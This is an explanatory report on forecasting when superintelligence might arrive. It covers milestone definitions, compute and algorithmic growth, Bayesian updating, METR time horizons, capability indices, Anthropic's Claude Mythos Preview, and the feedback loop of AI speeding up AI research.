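# Factors that could speed the arrival of superintelligence, including generative AI in the creative industries

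## What a forecast of superintelligence says, and how new facts change it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the word for a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. Nobody has built such an AI, but several companies are trying to, and forecasters publish estimates of when somebody will succeed.

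Those estimates have changed a lot in the past two years, and there is news every month that might change them again, such as a stronger model, a bigger data centre, or a film that a studio made with AI. How much the news should change a forecast depends on exactly what the forecast was about and whether the forecaster had already accounted for it.

### Milestones and dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by a small nonprofit, defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This report uses that as its working definition from here on. "Much better" means that the AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at 1, superintelligence begins at 3. Nobody can measure ability directly on such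 a scale, and the group concedes that its way of estimating general skill from skill at AI research is very rough.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence more strictly than the AI Futures Project does. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. An AI could meet the AI Futures Project's definition without meeting this one, so a date forecast for the first can't be used for the second.

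Much of the forecasting concerns earlier milestones, which a company could recognise from its own hiring decisions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI that writes nearly all the code but needs an engineer's help twice a week might well not meet this definition.

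The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. It differs from the Automated Coder mostly in "research taste", the skill of setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2025 model's test for it is whether the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

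Nobody knows how long the gaps between these milestones would last. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, gave a 30% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. A claim that "AI timelines" have shortened is therefore incomplete unless we know which milestone the speaker means. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), makes the same complaint. Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation.

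A timeline should give probabilities for a range of dates. At the end of 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 90% chance by 2085. The 50% date is called the median forecast, and reporters tend to quote only that one. Writing "Lifland expects it in 2032" would have left out the 10% chance that it would arrive within about eighteen months and the 10% chance that it would not arrive by 2085.

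Many timelines are also conditional. When Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. The reasoning is that one can at least try to extrapolate how fast the technology could advance, whereas a slowdown depends on what governments and a handful of executives decide. A single number that mixed the two would be hard to interpret or correct, and of little use to someone deciding whether to slow down. The condition matters in practice, because Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anyone who wants to forecast what will actually happen has to add their own guess about such decisions, and that guess can only push the dates later.

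### What drives progress

Four inputs matter most. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a model gains from a given amount of compute. Research labour is the work of finding better algorithms, now done by AI agents as well as people. Data is what models learn from.

The first two factors, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, multiply. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a survey of the evidence that the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, estimates that training compute is growing by a bit more than 4x a year and that each unit of it goes 3x further each year. A company with four times last year's compute, used three times as efficiently, can do what would have taken twelve times the compute a year ago. Forecasters call this product effective compute. Genewein and colleagues divide its annual growth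 into 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from rising investment and 3x from algorithms. These multiply to 11.25x, which they round down to 10x to be conservative. They also cite an estimate of 6x for algorithms, which would make the total 22.5x, so the exact number is unreliable.

The split is still handy for judging how much any one input is worth. Because the factors multiply, their shares add up on a logarithmic scale, and on Genewein and colleagues' figures investment supplies about 38% of the growth. If investment stopped rising tomorrow, hardware and algorithms would still give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5x a year, and effective compute would go on growing at about 62% of its old pace, counted in powers of ten. (In practice it would be worse than that, since researchers need chips to test better algorithms on.)

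Research labour contributes to AI progress by improving algorithmic efficiency, but doubling the labour does not double the result, because experiments wait for compute and good ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project's previous model, from April 2025, did not account for ideas getting harder to find. It assumed that if AI made software research permanently twice as productive, efficiency would keep growing twice as fast. Fixing this, along with an overestimate of how much early AI tools would help, moved the group's forecast date for automated coding about two years later. Forecasters are therefore careful about *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. Lifland and colleagues stress that overall progress running 1.7 times faster is a much bigger change than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

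AI companies once looked likely to run short of good text for training. 80,000 Hours argues that a newer method largely solves this problem. Developers have a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, then train the next model on only the correct solutions. Lifland was less sure in 2025, and pushed his forecast later partly because model-generated data might be hard to rely on in some areas.

### Causes and signs

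A new development can be a cause, which makes superintelligence arrive sooner, or a sign, which only shows that superintelligence was nearer than people thought. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the development happening in secret. If superintelligence would still arrive sooner, the development is a cause.

Money for chips can itself speed the arrival of superintelligence, because an investor who pays for a new data centre raises training compute whether or not anyone reads about the deal. Solving a mathematical problem mostly doesn't have that effect. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of fifty unsolved research problems whose answers a computer can check, and 80,000 Hours notes that by September 2026 Epoch counted six as solved by AI. Those solutions don't help train the next model, but they are evidence about the abilities of the models that found them.

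AI that speeds up AI research is both a cause of faster progress and a sign that most forecasters had misjudged the present. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Faster research brings the next model sooner, and most forecasters had not expected so much acceleration so early. Someone who raises their estimate of the current pace because of the report, and then shortens their forecast again because research is now going faster, counts the same fact twice.

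### How far one fact should move a probability

Forecasters can weigh signs with Bayes's rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The LessWrong explainer *Bayes' rule* describes multiplying the prior odds (the odds before the evidence) by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds, then converting those into a probability. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

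Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of superintelligence before the end of 2029, which is odds of 1 to 3. The forecaster then finds evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if superintelligence is coming by then as if it isn't. The odds become 2 to 3, so the probability rises to 2/(2+3), or 40%. If the evidence were only 1.1 times as likely, the odds would become 1.1 to 3, and the probability would rise to about 27%.

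The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) uses the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that about one person in 15,000 has. A certain eye feature appears in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, a ratio of 10, but a person with the feature still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome. In the same way, if our forecaster and a sceptic both update correctly on evidence with a ratio of 2, the forecaster moves from 25% to 40% and the sceptic from 5% to just under 10%.

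The ratio can't be worked out from surprise alone. Lifland and colleagues write that even their most aggressive model-based forecast, less than three months old at the time, had put under 4% on AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more by November 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster at 25% for early arrival thought such a speed-up 10% likely if superintelligence was coming early and 2% likely if it wasn't, which makes it 4% likely overall. The ratio is 5, and the forecast rises to 62.5%. Another forecaster who thought the speed-up 4% likely in either case should be just as surprised but should not change their forecast. The evidence is also only METR's *report* of a doubling, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, so the ratio has to allow for the chance that such a report would appear even if progress had sped up much less.

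A result that everyone already expected from the trend should not change the forecast, because if both hypotheses made it nearly certain, the likelihood ratio is about 1. If a test result is 80% likely when superintelligence is coming early and 40% likely when it is not, a forecaster who gives early arrival a 25% chance should go up to 40% on seeing the result and down to 10% on not seeing it. The two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, so the average of the updated forecasts is 25%, the same as the original. Anyone who plans to shorten their timeline if the result comes, but leave it unchanged if it doesn't, has made a mistake.

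This counts against much of the reaction to METR's report. In an earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argued that people who made a big update were probably right to do so, but that the update also showed their previous estimates had been off, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing for months. That seems fair, though a company's statements about its own pace and an outside investigation of that pace don't deserve the same likelihood ratio.

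"Expected" here means what the forecaster expected, which may differ from the line on the chart. At the end of 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's co-author, thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, and he said in advance that he would count their merely continuing as evidence for shorter timelines. A single model above the line may change a forecast very little. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who didn't update much when two models, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, both beat expectations, reasoning that some models are bound to be big jumps. The forecast changed when the next round of models beat expectations again.

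Forecasters can guard against hindsight bias by writing down in advance how new facts would change their forecasts. Kokotajlo did this for revenue, saying that growth of 4x or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines and growth of 2x or less to longer ones. METR (2025) tried something similar with a small panel of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). It asked them how likely the rate of AI progress would be to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Tripling the rate means making about three years' worth of progress in one year.

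### From a faster pace to an earlier date

Different causes shorten the time to superintelligence in different ways. If superintelligence is *R* months away at the present pace of progress, and the pace rises by a factor of *s* and stays there, it will arrive in *R*/*s* months, which is *R* − *R*/*s* months sooner. A one-off gain, such as a trick that provides a month of progress and has no further effect, reduces *R* by one month.

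| Change | Saved if 24 months remain | Saved if 120 months remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pace 10% faster, lasting | about 2 months | about 11 months |
| Pace doubled, lasting | 12 months | 60 months |
| One-off gain worth a month | 1 month | 1 month |

A lasting change shifts a long timeline by more months than a short one, because it has longer to act. How much a shift changes the probability of arrival by a given date depends on how much probability the forecast puts near that date. If a forecaster gives a 12% chance of arrival in 2030, or about one percentage point per month, moving the whole forecast two months earlier adds about two points to the chance of arrival by the end of 2029.

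The table rests on some strong assumptions. It treats *R* as known, although forecasters disagree about *R* most. It also assumes that the speed-up starts today and applies to progress as a whole. If the 10% speed-up starts a year from now, it saves one month out of the 24 instead of two. If only investment rises 10% faster, overall progress speeds up by about 4%, because investment supplies 38% of the growth in effective compute on the figures above, and this saves a bit less than a month.

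The assumption most likely to fail is that the pace stays constant once it has risen. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. As a simplified example, if the pace starts at today's level and doubles smoothly every 12 months, 24 months' worth of progress at today's pace takes about 15 months. Small one-off gains would also save less time than they appear to, because once the pace has doubled, a month's worth of progress at today's pace takes only two weeks.

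Slowdowns run on the same arithmetic in reverse, and here forecasters have done the sums on real proposals. Anthropic put off the main phase of training for its next model by six weeks while its other research went on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Six weeks on the calendar of one training run is a very different thing from six weeks of progress. A rule that applies to every new model does more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors, and Lifland puts the effect at about two months for the Superhuman AI Researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A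 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find a delay of about four months for superintelligence from a 60-day wait, and 37 days from a 14-day one. The delay stays that small because research carries on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. (All these figures come out of the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not much of a check.)

### Where generative AI comes in

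Generative AI means models that produce new text, images, sound, video or computer code after learning from a very large number of examples. The creative industries are the businesses that make such things for a living, including film, television, music, publishing, games, advertising and design. Their use of generative AI might affect when superintelligence arrives in three ways.

One route is money, since income from studios and musicians could pay for training compute like any other income and so speed the arrival of superintelligence. 80,000 Hours puts the annualized revenue of frontier AI models (a recent month's or quarter's revenue, scaled up to a year) at over $100 billion, against a projected cost of about $10 billion to train a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Creative income would have to be large relative to that $100 billion to matter much. Serving creative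 customers can also slow progress, because chips rendering their video are not available for research.

Another is learning from video. Models may need to watch the world to understand it, in which case a company that trains a video generator is also working on a missing piece of general intelligence. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text in the world explains that pushing a table also moves the object on it. Within months, according to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could say what happens to the object with some consistency, and GPT-4 could do so easily. Video may still be useful, but this example doesn't show that it is necessary.

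The last route is evidence, where success at creative work would be a sign that superintelligence is close but would not speed its arrival. Recent progress has been fastest in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but no computer can check whether a song is good. 80,000 Hours says AI might stall at ill-defined, hard-to-verify work and remain a tool, though it judges that the newer training methods carry over to such work "at least a bit". A general-purpose model that is good at many kinds of commissioned creative work would be much likelier if superintelligence were close than if it were far off. A specialised generator that makes beautiful clips would be weaker evidence. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, from their definition of superintelligence because it excelled in a single domain. A video model could likewise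 be superb at its one job even if superintelligence were thirty years away, so the likelihood ratio for its best clip may be very close to 1.

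## Claude Mythos Preview and the faster rise in AI ability

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that scored well above the company's own trend line. A general-purpose model is better evidence about superintelligence than a video generator is. Whether the score was a reason to expect superintelligence sooner depends on what the trend line measures and how far models normally deviate from it. Forecasters mostly rely on two measures, METR's time horizon and the capabilities index.

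### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

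METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, participants were paid extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. They had no prior familiarity with each task, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and probably less for somebody who already knows the code.

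The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula, which for a task of length t comes to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is. METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, and it is always much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

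Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.6, which is a very shallow curve. Doubling the task from 12 hours to 24 only lowers the predicted success rate from 50% to 40%. A few lucky or unlucky results can therefore move the 50% point a long way, and METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The upper end is especially uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein of METR has insisted the warnings about noise are meant literally.

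Alexander Barry of METR showed that the fitted curve can behave oddly. He changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's results strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer flattened to account for careless mistakes on easy tasks. When he instead dropped the tasks that METR had made public, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on, the horizon was just over 7 hours. Both results are within the published interval, but they are a reason not to treat 12 hours as a precise measurement.

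### From seven months to four

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the horizon had grown much faster among the newer models. The last two columns below are calculated from METR's doubling times.

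| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from 12 hours to four 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 24 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7x | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 11 months |

The choice of row affects the forecast more than almost any single model could. A forecaster who extrapolates from models released since 2024 expects AI to complete four-week tasks 13 months sooner than one who uses data going back to 2019.

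Some of the speed-up came from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and lowering early estimates while raising later ones makes the trend steeper. METR also had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the level, at least for this kind of error.

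The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve relating the two, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

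The dates suggest that the recent burst came on the harder stretch of task lengths, after models had already crossed the easier one. On Lee's rounded figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. This check is crude, because it uses only three models and one endpoint is very noisy, but it suggests that correcting for difficulty would make the acceleration look bigger.

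METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

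### How a capabilities index works

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. An index avoids this problem by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI's index covers 37.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a smaller index made of mathematics tests. Each model gets an ability score θ. Each question gets a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

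p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer then searches for the scores that best reproduce the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a is 1, a model gets a question right half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test by using other models that took both tests. Finally, Epoch rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

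Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no good y-axis: no scale on which one more unit is always the same amount better, as one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. A point on an index built this way always represents the same change in the log-odds of answering a given question correctly, but not necessarily the same gain in usefulness or the same share of the remaining distance to superintelligence. When someone reports that an index is climbing twice as fast, the safest reading is that models are improving at this kind of question twice as fast.

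### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

It is easy to see a bend in a chart, so Epoch AI tested how well different curves predicted later data. It used four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some point and used it to predict what came next, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. It judged the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months.

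On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because companies have not trained their models for such constrained conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data there, so acceleration would have been hard to detect.

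I would put more weight on the evidence that progress sped up than on any estimate of how much. Several other accelerating curves fit each measure nearly as well, so Epoch declines to name a precise growth rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion from METR's data. All three measures that show acceleration also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

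### Reasoning models as an algorithmic discovery

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 all the major general-purpose models had this kind of training. They report that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of that year, and that such gains came largely without larger training runs.

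That last detail makes reasoning models an algorithmic gain, since the same amount of training compute now produced more ability. This gain can't be cleanly separated from the effect of added compute, because in the same months companies also began to spend far more compute on each answer. Reasoning models are also a cause of faster progress, not just a sign of it, because a company that had found the method in secret would still have had better models.

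Such a discovery can bring superintelligence closer even if its effect wears off. Suppose it doubles the pace of progress for two years, and then the pace returns to normal. Those two years contain four years' worth of progress, so everything afterwards arrives two years sooner. One reason to expect the effect to wear off somewhat is that reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so companies could multiply it many times over without buying many more chips. Once it takes up a large share of their compute, it can only grow as fast as their total compute does.

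A forecast extrapolated from models since 2024 already includes the faster rise, but it leaves out the chance of another equally good discovery. Bengio and colleagues take the episode as a hint that there are more to find.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. It held the model back from general release, and much of the alarm was about the model's skill at hacking. The jump in general ability got less attention, although it matters more to how soon superintelligence could arrive.

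Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index that adds internal tests. Before Mythos Preview, its models' scores had risen along a nearly straight line. With Mythos Preview included, Anthropic estimated that the slope had steepened by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on where the bend is placed. With a bend at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With a bend at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the steeper part covers only two months and depends almost entirely on one model. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, that slope would have been roughly half as steep.

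Mythos Preview's distance from the old trend line is a more reliable measure. The line through Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, which puts the model 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead of trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line, less than a month ahead and within the usual scatter.

A one-off jump of this size could bring later milestones forward by at most five months, but a lasting increase in the rate of improvement could bring them forward by years. Most of the argument in the spring was therefore about what explained the rise.

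The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought an unusually large training run was among the most likely explanations for the faster rise. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company that makes one exceptionally large increase in training compute gets a future model early, but it can't keep making such increases, and the long-run trend eventually reaches the same level. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation fairly well. Anthropic released it in the same month as Mythos Preview, and if the company had found something that improved all its models, Opus 4.7 should have shown some of the benefit, though it may have been too far along by then. The evidence against this explanation is thin. One outside guess put Mythos Preview's training compute at roughly what the industry's long-run trend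 would predict, and Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, without publishing the details.

It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic tuned Mythos Preview to its internal benchmarks, since it chooses the tests and watches the scores while it develops its models. Critics pointed out that the model looked close to trend on Epoch's broader index, and Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, used this as a reason for calm. But those estimates were made by converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so they can't show whether the scores were inflated. They do allow Mythos Preview to be compared with models from OpenAI and Google instead of with older Claudes. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the index. A company that is behind can rise above its own trend just by catching up, but the arrival of superintelligence depends on the best model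 from any company. I think this is a stronger reason to discount the jump than the suspicion of tuning.

METR's outside measurement of the model's time horizon should have settled some of this, since most of its tasks are private, but it confirmed only that the model was very strong, not how strong. Based on the index, Todd expected a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and about 6 hours at 80%. The longest task in METR's set took 30 hours, and METR didn't trust measurements above 16 hours.

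Lasting acceleration was the explanation with the largest consequences, but Todd thought it less likely. In one version, a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks can do the same over several months, so horizons start to grow faster and faster. One reader objected that getting good at tasks lasting weeks doesn't turn a junior developer into a senior one who can guide a project for years. In the other version, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to produce the jump. Todd thought earlier models had helped researchers too little for that.

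### What forecasters did in April

Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update, published on 2 April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five days later, so the announcement could not have prompted the change.

The evidence since Kokotajlo's December forecast was less dramatic. METR had published its faster doubling time in January, and Opus 4.6 had followed in February. But he had committed in advance to treating unbroken benchmark trends as evidence for shorter timelines, so a continuing trend was enough for him to shorten his forecast.

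Revising the doubling time can easily shift a forecast by a year or more. As an illustration (not the group's own calculation), suppose the Automated Coder needs a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Reaching that from 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is about 48 months at 196 days per doubling and 32 months at 131. The 16-month difference is about three times the most that Mythos Preview could have saved as a one-off.

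### Do benchmarks overstate usefulness?

SWE-bench Verified is a popular coding benchmark that uses real problems from open-source projects and marks a solution correct if it passes automatic tests. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 report that maintainers of such projects would have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that passed, so code that passes the tests is often not good enough to use. METR's warning is about agents that work without more careful prompting or human feedback, and an agent that could respond to a reviewer's comments would presumably do better.

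METR's horizon tasks have the same weakness. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived, because a computer scores them, they involve no other people, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. He also objects that the people who set the human times were a small and unrepresentative group. METR had itself listed most of the differences between its tasks and real work, but Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. I think that goes too far, because a test that is a poor guide to how useful a model is today can still be a decent guide to how fast models are improving.

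If measured horizons overstate real ability by a constant factor, models reach any given level later, but their rate of improvement is the same. If real ability is ten times lower than the measured horizon, models need 3.3 more doublings, which take 14 months at 131 days per doubling and 10 months at 89 days. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds an overstatement of about that size for the 80% horizons and estimates that it changes timelines by no more than about a year.

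A widening gap would be much more serious, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, believes the gap is widening. He points to data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. I take this objection most seriously because it concerns the rate of progress. Still, four months is a short period, and people may well give AI harder and vaguer work as the models improve, which would lower the measured figure.

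METR's numbers give some reason for caution. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from about 4.9 hours to 12, a factor of 2.4, while the 80% horizon rose from 49 minutes to 70, a factor of 1.4. This partly supports Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar, since the stricter 80% measure was roughly on trend during the months when many people felt an acceleration.

The November update included more direct tests of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A Superhuman AI Researcher differs from an Automated Coder largely in its ability to choose what to work on, so faster progress in coding and mathematics should bring forward forecasts for the Automated Coder more than those for superintelligence.

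### One model above the line, or several

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in April 2026 a forecaster gave a 25% chance that a lasting speed-up in AI progress had begun, and that a jump as big as Mythos Preview's happens in one release in ten if progress is steady and three in ten if it has sped up. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the forecaster should raise the estimate from 25% to 50%.

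That overstates the evidence for a faster trend, because people singled out Mythos Preview only after it stood out. If a company releases eight models a year, the chance that at least one stands out this much is 57% on a steady trend and 94% on a faster one. The ratio between these chances drops to about 1.7, and the forecaster's probability of a faster trend becomes about 36%. Todd thought a continuation of the trend would lead to something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and an acceleration in one to two. The two cases are about two years apart, so adding ten percentage points to the probability of the faster one brings the expected date forward by about two and a half months.

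If three such models in a row were independent evidence, their ratios of 3 would multiply to 27 and raise the forecaster's probability from 25% to 90%. But successive models from one company are never quite independent. They share methods, data and sometimes a training run, and if an index overstates the ability of one, it probably overstates the ability of the next.

Later scores above the old line also wouldn't be enough to show that the slope has doubled, since a one-off step would put them there too. After a step, the gap would stay at about 5.8 points, while a doubled slope would widen it by 1.1 points a month, to 12 or 13 points after half a year. By the autumn, the two explanations predicted clearly different scores.

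Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that this explanation fails once the unreleased models that METR saw at Anthropic are included. With those three models, all better than anything public, the trend line became about twice as steep from around October 2025, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR also ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause, which counts against the large training run as a full explanation. On Anthropic's index, the estimated pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. A forecaster who changed their forecast by a couple of months in April and by much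 more in November would have responded to the evidence about right.

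## AI used for AI research at Anthropic

If extra training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's models began to improve faster, the obvious candidate is the company's use of AI in its own research. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). When AI helps a company build better AI, each new model should help more than the last, and over a few years that could bring superintelligence forward by far more than a single jump like Mythos Preview's. But the effect could fade if research gets harder faster than the AI gets better.

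### How the loop works

Suppose a company trains a model that is good at research engineering. Its researchers use the model to set up experiments and read the results, so they can try more ideas each month. Some of those ideas raise algorithmic efficiency, so the company can train a better model or run more copies of the old one on the same chips. The researchers then have more help and can try ideas even faster.

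Using AI for AI research doesn't require new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, examines what would happen if AI did all the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. A "software intelligence explosion" would mean that progress kept getting faster under those conditions.

What works against the loop is that researchers find the easy improvements first. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put both forces into one equation:

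growth rate of S = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

S is software quality, L is research labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and a is a constant. The exponent α sets how much labour matters relative to compute. A λ below 1 means people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

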